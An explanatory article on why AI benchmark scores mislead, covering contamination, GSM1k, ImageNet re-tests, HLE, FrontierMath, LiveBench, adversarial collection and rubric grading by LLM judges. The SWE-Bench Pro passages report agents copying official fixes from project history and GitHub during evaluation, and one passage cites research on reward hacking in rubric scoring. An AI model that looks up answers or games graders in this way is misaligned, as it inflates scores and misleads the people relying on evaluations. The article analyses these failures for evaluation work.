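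GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to do so. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI does not say for how many tasks, or how much this exposure raised their scores. A model may also have learned from a fix that it can't reproduce.

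Success on a faulty item is another clue. One SWE-bench Verified task, which involves the Django software, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter appeared around Django 4.1. The model may have learned this from Django's public release notes, as a human developer might. Such knowledge is useful in ordinary work, but here it gave the model information that the task was supposed to withhold.

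Gema and colleagues saw something similar in MMLU. On professional law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. They suggest the models had memorized the key. This is plausible for questions with a wrong key, but less so for those that are merely unclear. For example, if a law question omits the country it concerns, a model that assumes the United States will often match the key without having memorized it.

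Researchers can also look for contamination by comparing how models do on familiar and unfamiliar material. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models saw only the text of a bug report and had to name the file that contained the bug. The models were right 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and 53% of the time on projects they had not seen. Ganhotra recounts a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which found that models did better on the items of two programming tests that most resembled their training data than on those that least resembled it, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of contamination, because common kinds of problems may be easier and famous projects may be better organized.

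Comparing results on older and newer tasks is a weaker method of detecting contamination. Liu and colleagues found no clear link between the year of a SWE-bench Verified task and how often the top ten systems solved it. But if all the tasks were old enough to be in the training data, there would be no uncontaminated tasks to compare with.

### GSM1k, a parallel test

The cleanest method is to write a new test that matches the old one and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school math problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The team matched GSM8k in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, and kept the new problems private.

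The comparison depends on how closely the new problems match the old ones, so the researchers checked this in several ways. People who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, human solvers finished an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. The new test was therefore about as hard as the old one, or slightly easier.

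The worst-affected models of 2024 scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, while the frontier models of the time showed little or no drop. Even the affected models could reason to some extent. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

Frontier developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or their models may have been strong enough not to need the memorized answers. Zhang and colleagues favor the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score didn't drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, a strong model's training data can be contaminated with almost no effect on its score, at least on easy problems.

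To test whether memorization caused the drops, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the old test. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd, one of the most affected models, did not assign the text an especially high probability. The Llemma models' training data included a few of the problems, yet their scores barely dropped. The researchers conclude that contamination explains only part of the inflation, and suspect that developers also trained on similar problems or chose the model version that scored best on the test.

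No comparable figure exists for today's frontier models on hard programming tasks. GSM1k shows that scores on a math test can be inflated by several points, but this doesn't justify subtracting 8 points from a 2026 score.

### Looking up the answer during the test

An agent with internet access may be able to look up a test's answers instead of remembering them. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from public projects, so the official fixes are online, and early versions of the test also left some of them in the project history on the agent's own machine. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models had copied fixes from that history.

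This kind of leakage is easier to measure than contamination, because a tester can block it and run the model again. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a frontier model that copied the official fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of them. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points on the 731-task test. The paper also cites a separate repair project in which blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures, while 15 failures became passes.

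Two-thirds of the copied solutions were to tasks the model could solve by itself, so a count of copied answers will overstate how much copying inflated the score. Even so, 16 points is twice the largest drop on GSM1k and nearly twice the spread of the top thirty systems on SWE-bench Verified.

### Tuning to a known target

A test can also lose its value without any leak. Developers compare many versions of a model and keep the one with the highest score, which is partly due to luck. On a 500-item test with scores around 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points. If ten versions are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will be about 2.8 points above the versions' true level on average. The versions tend to fail on the same items, which makes this inflation smaller, but it grows as developers try more versions.

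The classic study of this problem is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). By then, researchers had been tuning image-recognition models to the same ImageNet test photos for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues built a new test of 10,000 photos, taken from the same website and a similar period as the originals, and gave paid workers the same labeling instructions. Every model did worse on the new photos, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model fell from 83% to 72%.

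The drop could have three parts. The first is the adaptivity gap, which is score inflation from tuning to the old photos. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new photos are systematically harder. The third is chance, which can't explain much here because the margin of error on 10,000 photos is about one point.

Recht and colleagues argue that tuning was not the main cause of the drop. If it were, later models should have lost more points, because they had gone through more rounds of tuning. Instead, the better models lost slightly fewer, and each point gained on the old test was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The researchers also recovered almost all of the original accuracy by using only the easiest new photos, which suggests that the new test was harder.

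However, their argument about the size of the drops depends on the scale. For the same increase in difficulty, a model near the top of a test loses fewer points than a middling one, as item response theory predicts. In logits, the best model lost more (0.62) than AlexNet, a much older and weaker model (0.50). This conversion is only approximate because the photos vary in difficulty, but it suggests that tuning could have had a modest effect that the comparison in points would miss.

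The ranking is the stronger evidence, and it shows that years of tuning had produced mostly real progress. But the models' original scores ranged from 21% to 83%, so the ranking is weaker evidence about models with similar scores. The model that ranked first on the old photos ranked third on the new ones, and the model that had ranked fourth came first, though both scored 72.2% on the new photos.

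Developers can also tune language models to a test in more ways than they could the image models. They can gather or generate training data that closely resembles the test items, and results on GSM1k suggest that some had done so. Zhang and colleagues found that many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard did much worse on GSM1k's new problems. Tuning probably distorts the ranking most when developers compete for one well-known score and differ in how much they are willing to do to raise it.

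### Hidden differences and false ones

Easy items hide real differences between two models by shrinking the gap in their scores until it can't be distinguished from noise, but they don't favor either model. Faulty items that no system can pass legitimately have the same effect, and they also make a test look as if it has room for progress when it doesn't. Faulty items create false differences only when some systems can guess or remember the answers the tests accept.

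Leakage and tuning are the main sources of false differences between models, because some models have had more of the test in their training data and some developers have worked harder to raise their scores on it. Leakage can also hide real differences. If every model has memorized all the answers, they will all score close to 100%.

On SWE-Bench Pro, faulty tasks held scores down while copied fixes pushed them up, so a top score of 80.3% made the test look sound, with some room left for improvement. Dan and colleagues then repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. They also cut off the agents' internet access and graded every patch on a clean copy of the project. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the remaining tasks (99.4%).

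Some of that result is due to newer models, but the repairs clearly uncovered ability that the old version had hidden. In one task, a program had to list the applications on a Mac, and the tests expected "Sample" where the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". None of the systems the team had run on the old version passed. After the engineers added the missing rule, all five systems in the comparison passed. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 18 tasks that every system had failed before the team repaired the instructions.

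With the faults gone, the test clearly has too few hard items. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9%, with overlapping margins of error. The two were tied on 591 of the tasks, but on the 51 hardest, Astra solved 46 and Gemini 30. The team chose those 51 partly because models had failed them, which may exaggerate the gap, and Gemini often ran into the time limit. Still, the large difference on hard tasks appears as only two points in the overall score.

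The repairs could not remove what the models had learned in training. The projects and their fixes are older than the models, so some of the 99.4% may come from memorization. Only tasks that the models have never seen could show how much.

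## Can harder or fresher questions keep a test useful?

To fix tests that are too easy or have leaked, benchmark designers have tried four approaches that keep the question-and-answer format. They write harder questions, replace old questions with new ones, generate questions with programs, or ask people to write questions that a current model gets wrong. Harder questions can separate strong models, but they leak as easily as any others. New questions may still be too easy to separate models, even though they haven't leaked yet.

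### How Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known attempt at a harder test. The data company Scale AI built it with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and says nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions contributed. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The exam has 2,500 questions, 41% of them in mathematics. About a quarter are multiple choice, and the rest have a short answer that a grader can compare with the key.

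Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) kept easy questions out of *Humanity's Last Exam* by first testing each submission on several leading models of late 2024. They kept a short-answer question only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question if the models did worse than guessing. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening. Expert reviewers then cut these down in two rounds.

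A question with a wrong answer in its key passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that one in 20 of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key. Nearly all of those 3,500 would pass, and they would make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to the reviewers, more than five times the original error rate of 5%.

The reviewers could have caught these errors, but they did not have to check an answer in full if that took more than five minutes. In 2025 the research group FutureHouse compared the chemistry and biology answers with published literature and found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. AI World blames the model filter and the short reviews, which together favored trick questions. One asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth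 in a particular year. The answer key gives oganesson, but physicists have made only a handful of atoms of this synthetic element, and it may not be a gas.

Phan and colleagues partly confirmed the problem in their own follow-up, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The automated audit described earlier found major problems in 27% of a sample from the whole exam. These figures use different samples and standards of error, but even the lowest leaves a large share of the exam in doubt.

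### HLE scores from 2025 to 2026

| Date | Highest score listed | Model | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 9% | o1 | HLE at launch |
| August 2025 | 25.3% | GPT-5 | HLE |
| May 2026 | 46.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | HLE |
| August 2026 | 64.7% | Claude Opus 5 | HLE |
| November 2026 | 80.2% | Claude Fable 5.2 | HLE-Diamond |

The figures for August 2025 and May 2026 come from Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. Agarwal and Jain took the Claude Opus 5 figure from published results, so the test set-up may differ.

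The first row understates what the models of the time could do. They scored close to zero largely because the organizers had removed the questions those models could answer. A new model that was no better, but made different mistakes, would have scored higher. Some of the early rise therefore comes from the filtering, though filtering can't explain much of the climb from 25% to 65%.

HLE also asks models how confident they are in each answer, and the leaderboard reports a calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. GPT-5's calibration error was 50 points in August 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered nearly twice as many questions correctly, but its calibration error was 51 points on the later *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard in May 2026, so the same questions were still far from saturated as a test of calibration.

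### HLE-Diamond

In September 2026 the organizers released HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions they had cleaned and refined with help from outside researchers. Half of the questions test reasoning and the other half test knowledge.

Of the models released by November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest listed score on HLE-Diamond, 80.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 72.2%, Gemini 4 Neon 71.3% and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max 44.9%. Fable's lead over Astra is about four standard errors, which is large enough to identify it as the leader. The gap between Astra and Neon is less than half a standard error, which is too small to rank them.

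Fable's score also gives a rough check on the cleaning. If Fable was marked wrong on every faulty item, at most about 20% of HLE-Diamond is faulty, compared with the 27% that the audit found in the original. The true share may be much lower.

The jump from 64.7% to 80.2% reflects a stronger model, better answer keys and a different mix of questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods, states that the company's scores on the two sets are not directly comparable. The company used to run HLE on only the 2,158 questions without images, but 272 of the 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions have one. A model that can't process images gets only the text of those 272 but is still graded on all 1,000, which could lower its score by up to 27 percentage points.

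### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, is harder still. Its problems take a specialist hours or days. A model can reason and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns the answer, usually a number or a formula. A script checks the answer. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of it. In 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 private ones (13%) in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

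Hard problems are also hard to check. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count was higher, at 42% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems needed correction or removal. If no model could get credit on those, the highest possible score on the original Tier 4 was about 62%. Readers who saw a score of 13% in 2025 would have assumed that models had far more room to improve than they did.

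The corrected Tier 4 stayed useful for only about three months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model. On September 12, 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch AI now considered the tier saturated.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which is a good reason to treat OpenAI's scores with caution. But models have now solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, including those Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI, so access can't be the main explanation for the models' success.

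Tier 4 was also too small to rank models with similar scores, even before it saturated. With 41 private problems left, an unpaired comparison can distinguish two models scoring around 50% only if their scores differ by more than 20 points. Hard tests are often this small because each problem takes an expert a long time to write and another expert a long time to check.

Epoch AI then used questions that nobody knows the answer to. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. The test needs no answer key, so errors in one can't affect the scores, but someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. At launch, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%) and the other four systems solved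 none. Scores had plenty of room to rise, but they barely distinguished the systems. Once a solution becomes public, later models can also look it up or memorize it.

### Questions with dates

A test can limit contamination by using only material that is newer than a model's training data. LiveCodeBench, which Jain, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, collects problems from the programming contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. It records each problem's publication date so that evaluators can score a model only on problems published after its training data ends.

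The dates also reveal contamination. One DeepSeek model from 2023 did much worse on LeetCode problems published after August of that year, shortly before the model was released. A sudden drop at that point is better evidence of contamination than a general difference between old and new problems, because contests rarely become harder suddenly.

This precaution uses up questions quickly. LiveCodeBench's sixth release has 1,055 problems from 24 months, or about 44 a month. If two models score around 80%, an unpaired comparison on the full set can detect a gap of about 3.4 points. If only the last three months are safe to use, about 130 problems remain, and the gap must be nearly 10 points to be detectable. The newest model, usually the one people most want to measure, has the fewest clean questions.

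White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) built LiveBench from recent mathematics competitions, news articles, research papers and datasets, along with harder versions of older tasks. Every question has an answer that a program can check. The team planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so that the whole test would be replaced in six months, and to wait a month before publishing the newest questions.

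Neither method makes questions harder. LiveBench's top five models were practically tied despite the updates. If contest problems stay at the same difficulty while models improve, each new batch will be easier for the models than the last. Updates also stop protecting against models having seen the questions in training once they end. The sixth release of LiveCodeBench only includes problems up to April 2025, so a model trained on later data could have seen all of them.

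### Questions from templates and graphs

A program can produce new questions much more cheaply than people can. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics test, into templates. One of them works roughly like this:

A woman gives her nephew x building blocks, y stuffed animals and z stacking rings. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the number of toys to t. How many balls are in the tube?

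The answer is t − (x + y + z). The original problem uses 31, 8, 9 and 62, so the answer is 62 − 48 = 14. The generator can replace these numbers with 47, 26, 58 and 240, which makes the answer 240 − 131 = 109. It can also change the names and the family relationship. Conditions on the numbers prevent absurd results, such as a negative number of balls.

A model that has memorized "14" will fail when the numbers change, but one that can add three numbers and subtract the sum will solve almost every version, because the method and the number of steps stay the same. Larger numbers make the arithmetic slightly harder, but this makes little difference for a current model and none for one that can run code. As with MGSM's translated problems, 5,000 questions from 100 templates provide far less evidence than 5,000 independent questions.

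Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of a 100-question test and tested 2024 models on them. Scores varied between versions by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance could produce much of this variation, which people often cite as a sign of fragile reasoning. At 80% accuracy on 100 questions, the standard error can be as large as 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such results would then typically be about 18 points apart. Better evidence of fragile reasoning is that most models scored lower on average on the new versions than on the original problems, and that changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

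Changing the structure of the problems made them harder. When the researchers added two clauses to each problem, which meant more steps to solve it, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from about 79% to about 42%, while GPT-4o's fell from about 95% to 88%.

DyVal, which Zhu, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023, generates the problem's structure as well. For an arithmetic problem, it builds a graph whose starting points hold numbers and whose other points hold operations. A small graph might set a = 6, b = 4 and c = 5, then define d = a + b and e = d × c. The program turns these relations into sentences, which it can shuffle, and adds a question about the value of e. It computes the correct answer, 50, from the graph. The designer can make the problem harder by adding layers, inputs per operation or irrelevant facts. DyVal uses similar graphs for logic and for finding paths through a network.

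Adding steps to a problem gives the designer control over difficulty, though of a narrow kind. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will solve 90% of 10-step problems but only 37% of 100-step ones. A model with a tenth of that error rate will solve 90% of the 100-step problems. Adding steps can keep scores below the ceiling indefinitely, but the test increasingly measures how long a model can go without an error, which may not matter to a user whose model can run Python.

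Variants of a question can be useful even if they're no harder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are consistent on questions that people find easy. It has 544 prompts, grouped in families of four related ones. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. When the models had to succeed on every variant in a family across repeated attempts, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Scoring the same questions more strictly revealed differences between the models that the usual score had compressed.

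### Questions written to fool a model

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) built *Dynabench*, a web platform for continuously searching for difficult questions. A person writes an example, such as a film review whose sentiment the model must judge, and immediately sees the model's answer. If the model is wrong, other people check whether the writer's own answer is right. Verified examples go into the dataset. The researchers can then train a new model on them and start another round with that model.

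The human check removes many questions with wrong answer keys, which would accumulate under a filter that simply keeps whatever models fail. Each round also gives developers direct information about what the current model gets wrong.

The objection is that the resulting test depends on the model that people attacked. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020), an earlier project of the same kind, shows how large this effect can be. Models must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33%. The first round's test set contains only examples that had fooled a particular version of BERT, a language model from 2018, so that model scored 0% on it. The same model, unchanged, scored about 29% on the next two rounds, which people had written to fool other models.

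Bowman and Dahl argued in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) that examples chosen because one model fails on them can overrepresent that model's quirks and leave out abilities it already has. A rival with different weaknesses will then look better than it should, and a later model that loses one of the omitted abilities may score no lower. Choosing questions that several models fail, as the HLE organizers did, reduces the dependence on any one model but doesn't remove it.

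A milder filter drops only the questions that models already solve reliably. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2 because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts. This removes questions that no longer tell those models apart, but it keeps every question whose answer key is wrong, so the share of wrong keys rises by up to 75%. The lower scores on the remaining 40 may also make the test's ability to separate models seem to have improved more than it has. On SWE-bench Verified, dropping the tasks on which top systems agreed widened the spread of scores but did not separate any systems ranked next to each other.

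### Comparing scores when the questions change

All four repairs make scores harder to compare over time, because 70% on this year's questions may reflect more or less ability than 70% on last year's. A higher score alone can't show whether the models improved or the test became easier.

Educational testers handle this with anchor items, questions that appear in both the old test and the new one. Suppose model A scored 70% on last year's test and model B scores 70% on this year's. Both also answered the same 100 anchor items, on which A got 60% and B got 75%. Using the item response formula from earlier, and treating the items within each test as equally difficult, the difference in ability is

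ln(0.75/0.25) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.69 logits

Since each model scored 70% on its own test, the new test must be harder by the same 0.69 logits. Model A would have scored about 54% on the new test, so there was a large improvement even though the two scores were equal.

But 100 anchor items give only a rough link. The 95% margin of error on the difference is about 0.6 logits, which puts A's likely score on the new test anywhere from 39% to 68%. More anchors would help, but that means keeping more old questions, which are the most likely to leak. If B had memorized ten anchor answers that it would otherwise have missed, more than two-thirds of its apparent lead over A would come from leakage. A test like LiveBench, which keeps many questions from one month to the next, links neighboring versions well, but the errors add up over many versions.

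The more direct method is to run old models on the new questions. Epoch AI did this for a selection of models after correcting FrontierMath. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly similar. Without these reruns, the higher scores would have looked like a sudden advance in AI mathematics.

Re-running a test can be expensive. *FrontierMath Erdős* allows $300 per problem, so testing one model can cost up to $20,400. The evaluator needs new answers from the model if a question's wording changes, but if only the answer key or the grading changes, they can regrade saved answers, which costs less.

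Evaluators can't run a new test on an old model once its developer has withdrawn it and nobody outside has a copy. The model's result then stays on the old test's scale. Evaluators can still connect the two scales through other models that were run on both tests, but with more error, and any particular strengths the withdrawn model had on the new questions remain unknown. It is therefore best to run the new test on models that are about to be withdrawn while they are still available.

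Withdrawals affect the grading too. Artificial Analysis had to replace the language models that graded its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, and its office-work test, GDPval-AA, after their developer retired them. A change of grader can move scores even if the questions and answers stay the same. The company chose Qwen3 235B to play the customer in another test partly because its weights are downloadable, so the company could count on the same version remaining available. Open-weight models make good permanent reference points for this reason, though they trail frontier models and so reveal less about the hardest questions.

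### How much time the repairs bought

No study has compared these repairs on otherwise identical tests, so the histories of individual benchmarks give only a rough idea of how long each repair keeps a test useful.

| Benchmark | Main repair | Released | Later status | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Harder questions | November 2023 | Epoch AI declared it saturated in May 2026 | 30 months |
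| HLE | Harder questions | January 2025 | Artificial Analysis replaced it with HLE-Diamond in October 2026 | 21 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Harder questions | July 2025 | Saturated by September 2026 | 14 months |
| LiveCodeBench | Dated questions | March 2024 | Artificial Analysis dropped it in January 2026 | 22 months |
| LiveBench | Regular replacement | June 2024 | Top five practically tied by about the end of 2025 | about 18 months |

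These tests ended in different ways. HLE still had some headroom when Artificial Analysis replaced it, while LiveBench's tie reflected stagnation, which better models could break. Models also improved faster while the newer tests were in use. Tier 4 was much harder than GPQA Diamond but lasted about half as long, which is stronger evidence about the models of 2026 than about the value of hard questions.

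Harder questions have clearly kept tests useful for longer, usually by one to two and a half years. It is unclear whether fresh questions alone have done the same. Artificial Analysis removed LiveCodeBench, which adds new questions over time, and MMLU-Pro, a static test, in the same revision.

Dated questions mainly help keep scores meaningful, which is valuable even if the test saturates just as soon. Tests built from generated questions can avoid saturation indefinitely if the designer keeps adding steps, but they cover a narrow range of abilities. Adversarial collection can continue for as long as people can find models' mistakes and someone pays them to look, though each round needs a new way to compare its scores with those from the previous round.

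Combining difficulty with freshness doesn't guarantee that a test will stay useful either. First Proof (2026) gives AI systems ten new research problems in each batch, all with known solutions of at most 12 pages. In June 2026 the best model solved six or seven, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). In October the best system, ProofCouncil, which runs GPT-6 Astra many times, solved nine. It had solved seven in the previous batch, but with ten problems per batch that gain is only a little over one standard error, and the problems were different.

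The project also takes far more human work to grade than a test with an answer key. Thirty experts met for two days to grade the October solutions for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven of the ten problems, but the reviewers found its citations adequate in only four solutions.

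## How does rubric grading work, and can the graders be trusted?

Expert grading, as in First Proof, takes a lot of time, and rubrics can save much of it. Experts list in advance what a good answer should contain, and a language model, known as an LLM judge, checks each answer against the list. This lets designers test models on work with no single right answer, such as medical advice or research code. Using such tasks doesn't by itself delay saturation, since Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between open-ended tests and closed-ended ones. Rubric grading also adds new sources of error, because the score depends on the criteria, the rule for combining them and the judge.

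### From criteria to a score

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a message for the model to answer. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries. HealthBench has 48,562 rubric criteria, roughly ten per conversation.

To write a rubric, a physician reads a conversation and lists what a good reply should do. If someone writes about chest pain, one criterion might be that the reply tells them to call an ambulance. Each criterion carries a number of points, and criteria that describe something a reply should not do carry negative points. The judge, normally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time, without the points, and decides whether the reply meets the criterion. A program then adds up the points for every criterion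 the reply met and divides by the highest possible total.

Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and a penalty of 5 points for recommending a dangerous drug. A reply that meets all three criteria but also recommends the drug scores (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for avoiding a penalty and divides by all 15 points. Under this rule, the dangerous reply scores 0.67, and a blank reply scores 0.33 because it recommends nothing dangerous.

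The point values are a matter of judgment. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival medical benchmark, objects that HealthBench gives no transparent reason for weighting one element above another.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers without looking at the original code. An author of each paper helped write its rubric, a tree that starts from a broad goal, such as reproducing the paper's main contributions, and splits it into smaller and smaller requirements. The 20 trees end in 8,316 requirements that a judge can mark as pass or fail. Each requirement higher in the tree gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a goal has one part with weight 3 that is half complete and another with weight 1 that is fully complete, its score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1)/4 = 0.625.

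The lowest-level requirements check whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, and whether the results matched the paper. An agent can therefore earn credit for correct code that never ran. The agent doesn't see the rubric, and the testers run its code on a fresh machine so that it can't pass off typed-in numbers as results.

In April 2025 the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. On a subset of three papers, the best of three attempts by machine learning PhD holders and students scored 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 scored 26.6%. The models' ranking depended on the scaffold. When Starace and colleagues stopped agents from finishing early and told them to work piece by piece, o1 rose to 24.4% and Claude fell to 16.1%.

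*RubricBench* (2026) found that model judges did worse with rubrics they had written themselves than with human-written ones, and that extra computing at test time did not close the gap. Human-written rubrics can be slow to produce, though. Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks to write.

### Weighted, all-pass and blocking rules

The same verdicts can produce very different scores. In a version of the earlier example without the penalty, the three criteria are still worth 5, 3 and 2 points, but the 5-point criterion is blocking, so an answer that misses it is unacceptable whatever its other merits.

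| Criterion missed | Weighted | All-pass | Blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 points | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 points | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 5 points (blocking) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A weighted score gives half marks to an answer that misses the essential point, while an all-pass rule fails an answer that misses a single detail. Artificial Analysis uses all-pass scoring for GDP.pdf, a test with 100 tasks in which models answer questions about long documents.

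All-pass scores fall quickly as rubrics get longer. A model that meets each of 20 independent criteria 95% of the time passes 36% of tasks (0.95²⁰). One that meets each criterion 99% of the time passes 82%. The two models are 4 points apart under a weighted rule and 46 points apart under all-pass.

All-pass grading widens the gap between models' scores on a saturated test, but it doesn't necessarily make the models easier to distinguish, because a pass-or-fail result varies much more from task to task than an average over 20 verdicts does. If the criteria have equal weights, the weighted and all-pass rules both need about seven tasks before the expected gap between these two models reaches 1.96 standard errors. For models that meet 95% and 96% of criteria, the weighted rule needs about 165 tasks and all-pass about 260. The better reason to use all-pass is that some work, such as a legal filing,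 may be useless if any part of it is wrong.

All-pass scoring also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge gets each verdict wrong 2% of the time, and its errors are independent, 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% of perfect answers will fail a 20-criterion rubric. A model that answered every question perfectly would then average about 67%, compared with 98% under a weighted rule.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three frontier models. GPT-5, the most accurate judge, disagreed with the majority on about 7% of verdicts in medicine and in science. In medicine, 3% of all its verdicts rejected criteria that the majority had accepted. A judge that wrongly rejected criteria at a rate of 3% would fail 46% of perfect answers on a 20-criterion rubric that requires an answer to meet every criterion. These rates are approximate because the majority can also be wrong, but they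 suggest that long all-pass rubrics need either a very accurate judge or a way to recheck failures.

### FrontierCode

FrontierCode, a programming benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, uses a blocking rule as a compromise. The benchmark is meant to measure whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's patch, which is a higher standard than passing tests (Lu, Pan et al., 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks and rubrics, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

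A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and other patches receive a weighted score. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. To check the agent's own tests, the graders run them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. Other checks limit which files the patch may change, and an LLM judge reviews qualities such as readability. Correct solutions can use different function names from those in the tests, a common reason for wrong rejections on SWE-bench Verified. A language model therefore adapts the tests to the agent's names before running them.

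These criteria can be demanding. In one task, the agent must route all of a program's warnings through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a multi-line warning but wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The program's output is the same either way, but if someone later changed where the function sends its messages, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainers made this requirement a blocking criterion, so the patch scores zero.

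Before accepting a task, Lu and colleagues try to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution and to write a valid solution that the rubric wrongly rejects. They also write four solutions of different quality to check that the scores spread out. They report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro, but Cognition made this comparison itself, and SWE-Bench Pro is a low standard because many of its tasks are faulty.

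Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more blocking criteria. It also puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists elsewhere, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on 1.1 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
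| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

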